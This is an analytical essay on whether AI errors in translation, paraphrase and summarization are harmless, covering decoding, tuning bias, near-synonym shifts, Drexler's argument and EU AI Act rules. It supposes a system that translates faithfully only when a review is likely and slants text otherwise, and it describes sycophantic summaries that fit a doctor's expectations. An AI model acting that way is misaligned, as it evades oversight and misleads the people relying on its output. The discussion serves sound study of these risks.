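# Are AI errors harmless when a task allows only a few right outputs? Translation, paraphrase and summarization

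## How a model chooses words when the source fixes the content

Translation, paraphrase and summarization turn an existing text, called the source text, into a new one with the same content in another language, in other words, or at a fraction of the length. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. The source text determines most of the content of a correct output, so the model is mostly left to choose the wording. For example, a French version of an English tenancy notice must give the same rent, date and duties as the original.

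Some people infer that a model can do little damage when the source fixes the content, because it chooses among phrasings that mean nearly the same thing and anyone who doubts the result can compare it with the source. Others answer that a single word can make the difference between an option and a duty, and that small differences add up if they lean the same way across many texts. Judging between these views requires knowing how a model chooses one word over another, and how two words that look interchangeable can differ.

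### Constrained and open-ended tasks

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, distinguish directed from open-ended generation. In directed generation, the output is a constrained transformation of the input, as in translation, summarization, or turning a table of figures into prose. In open-ended generation, such as writing a story or continuing a passage, the context limits what can come next but still leaves a lot of freedom. Some tasks, such as dialogue with a goal, fall in between. Paraphrase clearly belongs with the directed tasks, which can more plainly be called "constrained tasks".

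*Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) states the same contrast more exactly, using two sets for every prompt, the set of all correct outputs and the set of outputs the model can produce. The correct set is smaller for "Write an email to Dan" than for "Write an email". The size of the model's set equals the size of the correct set plus an error, which can be negative or positive. If the error is negative, the model's outputs vary too little, and it tells everyone the same joke, for example. If the error is positive, the model's set includes false answers, which is the failure to worry about in a constrained task.

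The candidate set for a translation (the outputs that a competent reader would accept) is small compared with the set for a short story, but it rarely contains only one output, so the model still has to choose. The size of the set is only part of what matters. Two sets of the same size can contain different outputs, and a model can stay within the correct set and still return one output far more often than the rest.

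### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend on the source text *x* and on the output so far. The probability of a whole output *y* of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

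P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) uses the logarithm of this product, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The sum has no separate term for the consequences of an error. Replacing "fix" with "repair" changes one term and perhaps some later ones, and so does replacing "may" with "should". The model can treat one swap as more serious than the other only if training has already built that difference into the probabilities.

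A decoding rule then turns probabilities into text. Suppose that after the words "some tenants" a model gives "may" a probability of 50%, "can" 30% and "should" 15%, with the last 5% spread over thousands of other tokens. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial sentences in parallel and keeps the best-scoring few at each step, so it looks for a probable sentence and not just a probable next word. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

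Most practical sampling rules trim or reshape the list of candidate tokens before drawing from it. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, so the group is larger when probability is spread across more tokens. Temperature divides all the scores by a constant before they are converted into probabilities, and a constant below one favours the highest-scoring tokens. These rules affect the same three words as follows.

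| Decoding rule | "may" | "can" | "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% |

When a model "chooses" between near-synonyms, a rule picks from a list of scored options. With the same model and source text, "should" appears in about one output in six under one common setting and never under another.

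### What tilts the scores

Training raises the probability of the text in the training data, so a word that appears often in a given context gets a high score there. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, tested how this affects the choice between two words when the source favors neither. They took ten words from the target-language side of their training data and replaced every occurrence of each with one of two substitutes, at a rate they controlled. Then they trained a new translation model and counted how often it used each substitute. Under sampling, the model used them at nearly the same rate as the data. Under beam search, it used the more common one more often than the data did. These were dedicated translation systems, whereas chatbots usually sample, so the amplification by beam search does not carry over directly, but the preference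 learned from the data does.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) complicates the idea that models simply favour common words. It tested five models, including GPT-5.5, by giving them a word to translate and a definition that contradicted the word's familiar meaning. Across the models, 75% of translations followed the supplied definition and 19% followed the familiar meaning. The models followed the definition less often when the source word was frequent (70.9%) than when it was rare (79.0%), but the frequency of the word in the target language made no significant difference. In this test, then, frequency strengthened the link between a source word and its usual meaning, but did not generally pull models towards common output words.

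The other tilt comes later, when developers tune a model on human preferences. Raters compare answers, and the tuning makes the kind of answer they favour more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a bias towards typical text, meaning text to which an untuned model already gives a high probability. They write the reward that the tuning pursues as

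reward = true quality + α × log P_base(output) + noise

where P_base is the probability under the untuned model and α measures the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, each pair with the same prompt and the same mark for correctness, and looked at which answer the raters had found more helpful. If typicality did not matter, α would be zero. It came out at 0.57 with one base model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another.

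The next step in *Verbalized Sampling* is a derivation. If tuning maximizes this reward while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its untuned version, the result is

P_tuned(output) ∝ P_base(output)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among outputs of equal quality, the exponential factor is the same and drops out. Only the first factor is left, and since γ is greater than one, it favours whatever was already most typical. If the untuned model would use two wordings 60% and 40% of the time, the split becomes 69 to 31 with γ = 2 and 88 to 12 with γ = 5. The paper is mainly about jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers, but the algebra applies to any outputs of equal quality. Near-synonyms in a translation are equally good or nearly so, at least to a rater in a hurry, and a rater who overlooks the difference between "may" and "can" will score them equally even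 where the source does not justify it.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines how such preferences might affect single words. Juzek and Ward had the untuned and tuned versions of a small Llama model, made by Meta, continue thousands of medical abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the untuned version, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. They then asked recruits to choose between pairs of abstracts that were alike in length and content but had many or few of these words. The recruits preferred the version with more of them by 52.4% to 47.6%. Juzek and Ward propose that tuning on very many judgements entrenches this slight preference. The evidence for this is indirect, because the two Llama versions differ in more than preference tuning, and the recruits leaned the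 other way in the pairs containing "nuanced".

Tuning also leaves fewer plausible next tokens, so the decoding rule matters less. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this narrowing with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the effective number of plausible next tokens. Tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and at the start of an output it could fall from 12 to 1.2. On a test of science questions, looser decoding settings lowered the accuracy of an untuned Llama model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but lowered its tuned counterpart's accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

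Whether such narrowing is desirable depends on the task. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that it may be desirable when there is one correct answer, as in arithmetic, because the probability may be gathering on that answer. Some parts of a translation have one correct answer, such as the date in the notice, but others, such as the verb beside it, do not. Tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's choices. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example answers can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. But when narrowing does occur, the model becomes consistent, so if it prefers the wrong one of two close words, it will repeat that word in every document.

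### What near-synonyms share and where they differ

How much a model's choice between similar words matters depends on how those words differ. In *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, Edmonds and Hirst (2002) hold that exact synonyms, which can be swapped in any context without changing truth or effect, are very rare if they exist at all. Near-synonyms, which share a core meaning but differ in the details, are common. "Lie", "untruth" and "fib" all mean a false statement, but a lie is deliberate, an untruth may come from ignorance, and a fib is deliberate and trivial.

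Some of these differences are in what the words denote or imply. "Error" suggests blame more strongly than "mistake", and a forest is larger and wilder than a wood. Others are in attitude. The same person is "skinny" to a critic, "slim" to an admirer and "thin" to someone trying to be neutral. Words can also differ in style, as "drunk" and "inebriated" do, or in which words they usually appear with. People say "a daunting task" but not "a daunting job".

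The line between the core meaning and the details is harder to draw. Edmonds and Hirst argue that it depends on granularity, the level of detail at which one describes a meaning. In a coarse description, "forest" and "wood" both mean a tract of trees, and only a finer description separates them. As a working test, they suggest that if several languages each have reasonable words for a concept, that concept is probably the shared core, and the words for it within each language are near-synonyms.

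A translator usually chooses between near-synonyms and seldom between exact equivalents. German *Wald* covers "forest" and some of what English speakers call "woods". French *bévue* could become "error", "mistake", "blunder", "slip" or "lapse", and each of these loses a nuance or adds one. The wordings that a constrained task allows are therefore only roughly equivalent, and whether their differences matter depends on what the reader needs. A hiker can ignore the difference between a wood and a forest, but an employee may care whether a report calls their conduct a "blunder" or a "slip".

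### Kinds of meaning shift

A meaning shift is a difference between what the source and the output assert, require, imply or evaluate. Six kinds recur in translations, paraphrases and summaries.

| Kind | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | "Do not refrigerate" | "Refrigerate" |
| Modality | "Members may attend" | "Members should attend" |
| Scope | "Some patients improved" | "Patients improved" |
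| Agent | "The bank lost the files" | "The files went missing" |
| Quantity | "Up to 20 guests" | "20 guests" |
| Attitude | "The minister said" | "The minister claimed" |

Only part of this list involves near-synonyms, such as "said" and "claimed". Losing "not" is an omission, and the bank disappears because the sentence structure changes.

A tenant might ask a model to put this sentence into simpler words: "The landlord said that some tenants may withhold rent until the heating works." Here "may" means "are allowed to." All four versions below would look correct to someone reading quickly.

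| Output | What a tenant does after reading it |
|---|---|
| "According to the landlord, some tenants may hold back rent until the heating is on again." | Finds out whether the permission applies to her, as she would have done with the original |
| "The landlord said that tenants may withhold rent until the heating works." | Stops paying, and falls into arrears if she was not one of the "some" |
| "The landlord said that some tenants should withhold rent until the heating works." | Stops paying if she is one of them, even if she would rather have paid |
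| "The landlord claimed that some tenants may withhold rent until the heating works." | Doubts the permission, and goes on paying or looks for advice |

English "may" would also be a problem for a German translator, who could not tell without the surrounding text whether to write *dürfen* (have permission to) or *könnten* (might). This is underspecification, where the source leaves open something that the output must state. Ott and colleagues give gender, tense and number as the usual cases.

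The output that keeps the meaning of the landlord's sentence departs furthest from its wording, while the other three each differ from the source by a single word. Ott and colleagues found a similar case in French, where their model translated "this election" as *ce choix* and the reference translation had *cette élection*. The two nouns differ in gender, so the words that agree with them differed too. As a result, the valid translation got a low score on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference.

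## The case that a constrained task keeps errors harmless

The view that errors in constrained tasks do little harm rests on four premises.

1. The source text leaves few acceptable outputs.
2. Those outputs lie close to one another in meaning.
3. The source text is still there, so anyone who doubts the output can check it.
4. A bounded task gives the system no occasion to pursue aims of its own.

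If all four hold, a model's errors in translation, paraphrase and summarization should be small, easy to catch and free of any hidden purpose.

### What each premise contributes

A small candidate set makes errors identifiable. Readers can disagree about whether a story went wrong, but a French version of the tenancy notice that gives a different date is wrong, and any bilingual reader can show it. Developers can therefore measure how often a system fails and train it to fail less. However, the claim that errors are small depends on the acceptable outputs being close in meaning, which a small set does not guarantee. A German translator of "may", for example, has two main candidates, *dürfen* and *könnten*, and they mean different things.

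That closeness holds only among the correct outputs. An error falls outside that set, and nothing so far limits how far outside. The best reply is that a competent model usually misses narrowly, and that a narrow miss does the reader little harm. Wide misses, such as an invented paragraph or a changed sum of money, are obvious to anyone who checks the source, so they get corrected. Some hospital studies found low rates of potentially harmful errors, which fits this argument. The argument fails for errors that are serious enough to hurt someone but subtle enough to go unnoticed, and much of the disagreement is about how common those are.

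Checking is more informative when a system has no aims, because its errors do not depend on whether anyone will review the work. Suppose a reviewer compares a random sample of 200 letters from a batch of 10,000 translations with their originals and finds four faulty ones. The best estimate is that about 200 letters in the whole batch are faulty. A system with something to gain might translate faithfully when a review was likely and slant the text otherwise, in which case the sample would reveal little about the other letters.

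A system without aims can still be biased in one direction, because its training data can make it favor one of two near-synonyms. The fourth premise rules out purpose as a cause of directional bias, but not other causes.

One can put the whole case as a product:

expected harm per document = chance of a meaning shift × chance that nobody catches it × harm if someone acts on it

If one document in 50 contained a shift in meaning and readers missed one shift in ten, one document in 500 would mislead its reader, and the harm would depend on how much the meaning had changed. The miss rate has to be measured on the shifts that actually occur, because readers who catch nine errors in ten overall may catch far fewer of the subtle ones.

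The conclusion also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a model does less damage when it translates a letter than when it decides what the letter should say. This is easy to accept and depends on only some of the premises. The stronger version is that people can use the output without reviewing it. This is hard to reconcile with the third premise, because the source protects readers only if someone consults it.

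### Drexler on translation as a safe service

The premise about aims comes from a debate over far more capable systems. Researchers who worry about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, have often pictured it as a single agent that acts to bring about a preferred state of the world. Such an agent would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, almost whatever its final goal was. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) instead pictured advanced AI as many services that each perform a task. Translation was one of his examples of a service that could be superhuman and still safe.

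Drexler argues that optimizing a translation system tends to keep it from making plans, even if it knows a great deal about the world. The task is bounded, because it has a definite product, the translated text, and episodic, because each job ends when that product is complete. Doing it superbly would require broad knowledge, and he mentions psychology, philosophy, history, geophysics, chemistry and engineering. But developers optimize the system for both quality and efficiency, he says. Computation spent on anything other than translating uses resources without any benefit, so strong optimization tends to remove it.

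Building a translation system is, like translation itself, an episodic task. A separate development process can do it, so the translator that people use does not need to modify itself. A stable product with a specific purpose is also easier to test thoroughly before release.

Drexler supports this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that a highly intelligent system could also have a goal that extends no further than the current page, in which case it would have no use for self-preservation or extra resources.

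He concludes that even superintelligent-level knowledge "need not in itself lead to strategic behavior", meaning behaviour chosen for its effects on the future state of the world. On this view, a highly capable translator need not behave strategically, but some still might. His argument also does not cover how often translations are wrong or how much harm the errors do. A system with no aims at all can drop the "not" from "Do not refrigerate", and a patient's medicine can spoil as a result.

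Drexler does not claim that people can rely on the translations. Readers could easily miss this limit, because the heading of the passage calls translation a "safe" service, and a safe translation ordinarily means a reliable one. Elsewhere in the report he counts unpredictable failures, adversarial manipulation and criminal use among the conventional risks that faster progress makes more urgent.

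Optimization removes whatever the measure of quality penalizes. It removes plotting because plotting wastes computation, but a wrong near-synonym takes no extra computation, so it remains whenever raters overlook it.

Drexler wrote the report before today's chatbots existed and reviewed it after GPT-4 was released. He found that its picture of AI as a set of services still fitted well, but he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single language model can translate, summarize, hold a conversation and write code. He thought further training and prompting could keep such a model to one job, imperfectly but within bounds. He found it much less reassuring that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of an agent with dangerous goals.

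This change weakens the fourth premise as a general claim. The translator of 2019 was a product that only translated, so the limits of the task also limited the system. Now translation is often one request among many to a model that may also search the web or send email. The premise remains plausible when the model only receives a text and returns another. When translation is one step in a longer job that the model carries out on its own, the task is no longer bounded in Drexler's sense, and his argument does not settle whether errors are harmless.

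### The exception in the EU AI Act

European legislators reached a similar result from a different starting point. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates systems according to the risk they pose. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including law enforcement, migration and the courts, that normally make a system high-risk. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop such systems or have them developed, must then meet requirements that cover accuracy and risk control, among other things.

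Article 6(3) makes an exception. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception applies when the provider intends the system to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
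- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the rules. The recital for this exception, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 53* page, includes two constrained tasks among its examples. Systems that improve the language of drafted documents, for instance by adjusting the tone or academic style, count as improving completed human work. "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" count as preparatory, along with tools for indexing and searching files. The exception covers preparatory tasks because, according to the recital, their output can have only a very low impact on the assessment that follows.

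The legal reasoning only partly matches the four premises. Language polishing fits them well, because a person has finished the text, knows what it should mean and can compare the two versions. Translation is exempted because it is a preparatory step, after which somebody else assesses the case. This reasoning allows for an inaccurate translation, as long as its errors do not affect the substance of the decision. That is most plausible when the official can also read the original.

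### Asylum, policing and courts in the draft guidelines

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out that May. They show how far the exception might extend in settings where someone can lose their liberty or their right to stay because of a mistake.

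| Setting | Not high-risk | High-risk, or likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Translating interview transcripts, summarizing them neutrally, correcting the grammar of a finished decision | Assessing an applicant's credibility, linking the applicant's statements to the law |
| Policing | Translating and transcribing evidence | Judging whether evidence is authentic or a witness credible |
| Emergency calls | Transcribing a panicked caller and picking out keywords | Comparing the transcript with earlier calls to help judge severity |
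| Courts | Transcribing hearings, proofreading a judge's draft | Identifying the relevant legal aspects of a case and summarizing the text for a judge |

The entries in the middle column have two legal bases. Some tools match none of the listed uses, so the high-risk rules don't apply to them. A tool that translates police evidence is one example, because the listed use is evaluating how reliable the evidence is. Other tools match a listed use but qualify for the exception, and their providers must document why and register the system in an EU database.

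According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page, a tool that translates an asylum interview for the case file is outside the listed use of lie detectors because it draws no conclusions about deception. A tool that translates transcripts to help officials examine an application is within a listed use, but the Commission treats it as preparatory. The Commission also treats a tool that produces neutral summaries as preparatory, provided that it does not advise on next steps or suggest outcomes.

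A summarizing tool loses the exception if it adds anything that is not in the applicant's statements, which is close to a requirement that summaries be faithful. But classification under the Act depends on the purpose that the provider defines, and the draft does not settle what happens when a tool meant to be neutral adds a detail by mistake. On the most natural reading, an occasional invented detail would be a defect in an exempt tool and would not make the tool high-risk. The mistake could do the same harm whether or not the tool is exempt. The European Commission says that asylum tools are high-risk partly because errors can cause harm, which may include wrongful refusal or exposure to removal and is sometimes irreversible.

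Courts provide the clearest example of a tool that can do harm and still fall outside the class. A speech-to-text system may transcribe a hearing, separate the speakers, add punctuation and correct legal terms, and its transcript may become part of the evidence. The Commission acknowledges that errors in the transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it places the system outside the class because its purpose is technical and it does not analyse or evaluate anything. The classification could change if another AI system then summarized the transcript or selected the key arguments.

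Summaries for other readers are treated more leniently. A tool that puts a judgment into plain language for a press release performs an ancillary task, and one that summarizes published decisions in a searchable database performs a narrow procedural task. The court has already ruled before either tool is used, although a judge might consult the database while working on a later case.

A tool that reviews election campaign texts may suggest rewording them to convey the sentiments or values the party prefers. The European Commission considers that such a tool could qualify for the exception, since people wrote the texts first. The rewording is meant to change the attitude a reader picks up from the text. The author agrees to the change and the voter never sees the earlier version, so "improving" a text in the legal sense can include changing its meaning.

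### Limits of the exception

The European Commission wants officials and providers to read the exception narrowly, because it departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished work, and adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt a system.

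Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. If a translation module belongs to an assistant that steers the examination of asylum claims, the whole assistant is high-risk, including the module. The same applies to linked AI agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. Under this rule, the risk of a bounded task depends on the larger job it belongs to, which answers part of the difficulty with Drexler's premise.

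A stricter test for language polishing is that it should not change the rights, protection, or legal or economic position of anyone the output may affect. Changing "may" to "must" in an official decision would fail this test, even if the new sentence read more smoothly.

Within these limits, a system that meets one of the four conditions counts as posing no significant risk without separate proof that it is harmless, even though the Commission accepts that certain risks might remain. Providers assess their own systems, but market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification, demand corrections, and impose penalties if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

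Under the text on its *Article 6* page, the European Commission must also narrow the exception by deleting any of the four conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. It can add or modify conditions if similar evidence shows that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. Studies of how translation and summarization tools fail could therefore lead to changes in the law.

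The exception has little practical effect for now, because the rules it lifts do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by amending the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III and cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

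The guidelines may change before then. The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. The law firm Cobalt, in an undated note on the amendments, says the Commission is still developing its guidelines on the Act.

### Which premises are open to test

Researchers can test three of the four premises by studying outputs and the people who read them. They can collect the outputs that competent readers accept for a given source and count them. They can compare what those outputs assert and check whether the differences cancel out across many texts or tend in one direction. They can also test whether the source protects anyone from errors by giving people or software a flawed output with its source and recording which errors they miss.

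The premise about aims needs different evidence, about what a system can do besides return a text and how it behaves when it has the chance to do more. Even if that premise is true, it does not establish how much harm an error does when there is no aim behind it. The AI Act adds another testable claim, that a translation or summary made before a decision does not change the substance of the decision.

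## Two replies: small word choices matter, and it depends on the use

There are two main replies to the claim that errors in constrained tasks are harmless. The first is that outputs with similar wording can have very different consequences. The second is that the number of candidate outputs alone is a poor guide to the risk, which depends on what people do with the text, which languages they use and who checks the result. A person can accept both replies, but they lead to different advice. The first suggests checking word choice even in routine texts, while the second suggests spending that effort on texts like prescriptions rather than menus.

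### One word can carry the instruction

An instruction can depend on a single word, and a model can change or add that word without changing the rest of the text. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Berlin Wall, which fell hours after a spokesperson mistakenly announced that the borders were opening "immediately".

Goodman, Yi and Morgan (2024), in their *JAMA* commentary *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, apply the argument to summaries of patient records. In a small demonstration, described in EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, Goodman gave GPT-4 a few anonymized clinical documents. One chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever". A doctor who read the summary might diagnose pneumonia when the original report would not have led to that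 diagnosis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), the extra word completes an "illness script", the pattern of symptoms doctors use to recognize a disease. Fever often accompanies chills and a cough, which probably made the model more likely to add the word and would make it believable to the doctor.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) report a similar case from doctors who tested a summarizing tool in San Diego. One doctor noticed that a cardiology note called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, "severe", while the summary called it "moderate". The article's discussion reverses this, with "moderate" in the note and "severe" in the summary. The direction matters because a patient with severe stenosis may need a new valve, while one with moderate stenosis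 can often wait.

Such examples show that one-word errors with medical consequences happen, but not that they are common. Goodman used only a small sample. In the San Diego test, reviewers of the doctors' comments on 147 summaries found five mentions of invented or incorrect content and 71 favorable remarks.

Goodman and colleagues also found that the same prompt, run on the same discharge documents, produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasized different parts of the patient's history. They argue that such differences could matter even if the summaries contained no errors, because the order and framing of information can change clinical decisions. There is no rule for which details a correct summary must include or in what order, so two summaries can both belong to the candidate set and still lead to different treatment. No one knows how often this happens, and Goodman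 and colleagues call for clinical studies to find out.

Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the request gave the doctor's concern as a heart attack or pneumonia. Goodman links this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia could get a summary that favors pneumonia and mistake it for independent support.

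### Fluent errors are hard to notice

Fluent translation errors are harder to notice than garbled sentences. Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan (2020), in *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation*, reviewed 45 sources on machine translation in medicine and law. They note that neural systems, which learn to translate from large collections of text, write fluently and idiomatically but may be less accurate than older systems. A reader who knows only the target language has little to judge by except how the text reads, so a fluent error gives them little reason to suspect a mistake.

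One of their examples is the English sentence "your child is fitting", which means that the child is having a seizure. In one test, a system translated it into Swahili as "your child is dead". A nurse who knew both languages would catch so large an error at once. The argument that these errors are harmless assumes that large ones get corrected because they are obvious to anyone who compares the texts, but a parent who knows only Swahili cannot compare them. At the bedside, the parent might see that the message was false, but on the telephone they would have no way to tell.

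In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) reviews recent research and names fluently worded mistranslations as one of the main pitfalls. A system can produce very readable discharge instructions for patients to take home from hospital and still get the dosage wrong.

Fluency can thus offset a gain in accuracy. Suppose an older system makes an error in 4% of its sentences and readers miss 30% of those errors, while a newer system makes an error in 2% and readers miss 60%. Both systems mislead readers in 1.2% of sentences. The newer system is still more useful because its correct sentences are easier to read, but it is no safer by this measure.

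Vieira and colleagues, however, found no documented case of machine translation causing unsuitable medical advice or another serious problem in healthcare. Their search ended in March 2019, before today's chatbots. The lack of documented cases is also weak evidence of safety when the errors are fluent, since a family that gives a child the wrong dose may never learn that the translation was wrong. Still, if dramatic injuries had been frequent, some would probably have appeared in the literature.

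### Small leanings add up

The third argument is about changes too slight to matter in any one text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who writes a post saying that AI might be useful in education. The person clicks a button to improve the post, gets a more enthusiastic version and publishes it. The change is small, and the person likes it. But they write that the same model may be "quietly nudging millions of users in the same direction".

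Some arithmetic shows why the direction matters. Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and a model edits 10,000 posts. The average edit raises the score by 0.02, but individual edits vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 54% of edits push the score up and 46% push it down, so one author would see little sign of a lean. Across many edits, the random part of the average shrinks with the square root of their number:

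standard error = spread / √(number of edits) = 0.2 / √10,000 = 0.002

The lean of 0.02 is now ten times the noise, because the random slips have nearly cancelled out and the lean hasn't shrunk.

| Number of edits | Average lean | Standard error | Lean divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |

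An author who edits a few posts a month could hardly detect the lean from their own results, but the company running the service could find it in a sample of several hundred. The calculation assumes the edits vary independently. If the 10,000 posts covered only a few topics, and the model made the same error on every post about a topic, chance could explain much more of the average.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar leanings in models from five families, perhaps because developers train them on much the same internet text. The leanings therefore may not cancel out across models, and a user who switches to another company's model may be nudged in a similar direction.

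A social network can then enlarge the shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a standard mathematical model of opinion in which people repeatedly average their starting view with the views they see in other people's posts. In the simplest version, AI editing changes a view *x* into

seen view = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the position toward which the AI pulls, and m is the weight that the original view keeps. With m = 0.96 and ν = 1, readers see a neutral view of 0.5 as 0.52. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 and gives that starting view 20% of the weight, with the other 80% going to what they read. The group settles at the value of *x* that solves

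x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.96x + 0.04)

which is about 0.57. The final shift is more than three times the size of the first nudge, because people read edited posts by authors whom earlier edited posts had already influenced. If everyone instead gives the starting view half the weight, the group settles at about 0.52 and the network adds nothing. Whether a small lean grows therefore depends on how far people follow one another, which varies between groups and topics.

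The argument from accumulation fits some harms better than others. Public opinion is a kind of average, so random errors in edited posts mostly cancel out and only a shared bias remains. In a hospital, random errors do harm even without a shared bias, because one patient's half dose doesn't offset another's double dose. Sycophancy biases outputs toward each user's expectations. These biases might cancel out across many doctors while still making each doctor more confident in a first guess.

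### Stakes, language and checking

People who give the second reply doubt there is a general answer. Briva-Iglesias thinks the question is now "for whom, in which language, for what task" language systems work, in what workflow and with what consequences, rather than whether they work.

The quality of an AI translation can depend on the target language, even when the task is otherwise the same. Briva-Iglesias describes one study in which GPT-4o translated children's discharge instructions into Spanish about as well as professionals did. In another, which compared Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, AI matched professional translators only in Spanish. An English dosing instruction has about as few correct translations in Somali as in Spanish, so the number of right outputs cannot explain the difference. The amount of digital text in each language is a more likely reason, since Briva-Iglesias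 reports weaker results for languages with little of it.

The purpose of a translation can also change the risk. Vieira and colleagues found that lawyers often consider machine translation low-risk for sorting through foreign-language documents before a trial. For documents that will serve as evidence, the usual advice is to get a professional translation. The sentences and their acceptable translations are the same at both stages, but an error that might only waste an hour during sorting could affect the verdict if it appeared in evidence.

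The expected-harm formula from the case for harmlessness can also express this view if its values are set separately for each use. The figures below are illustrative, with a severity of 1 for a disappointing meal and 1,000 for a hospital stay.

| Text | Chance of an error | Severity | Chance that nobody catches it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a dish on a menu | 10% | 1 | 90% | 0.09 |
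| Dosing instruction, no expert check | 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| Dosing instruction, checked by a bilingual pharmacist | 1% | 1,000 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Allergy warning on the same menu | 1% | 1,000 | 90% | 9 |

The unchecked dosing instruction is about 56 times as harmful as the description of the dish, although its errors are a tenth as common and readers catch more of them. It is more harmful despite having a smaller candidate set. A translator can describe a beef stew in dozens of ways but has little choice in how to translate "one tablet twice a day."

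The allergy warning has the highest expected harm in the table because almost nobody checks a menu. A restaurant that classed the whole menu as low-risk would overlook that risk. Stakes can differ from one sentence to the next, so a document's type is only a rough guide to how much harm an error could do.

*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) repeats the researcher Andy Way's rule of thumb that the level of automation should fit a text's value, risk and shelf-life. A social media message is low-risk because people are unlikely to reread it after a couple of hours. But the argument from accumulation applies to exactly these short-lived posts, so the two replies conflict here. The formula gives the expected harm of one document and doesn't account for the direction of errors, so a slant that nobody would notice in a single post looks negligible until someone adds up all the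 posts.

Averages can also mislead in hospitals. TechTarget reports that physicians reviewed 100 AI-written summaries of hospital stays and rated about 88% as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. When severity is this uneven, multiplying the average error rate by the average severity and the average miss rate can give the wrong estimate of harm.

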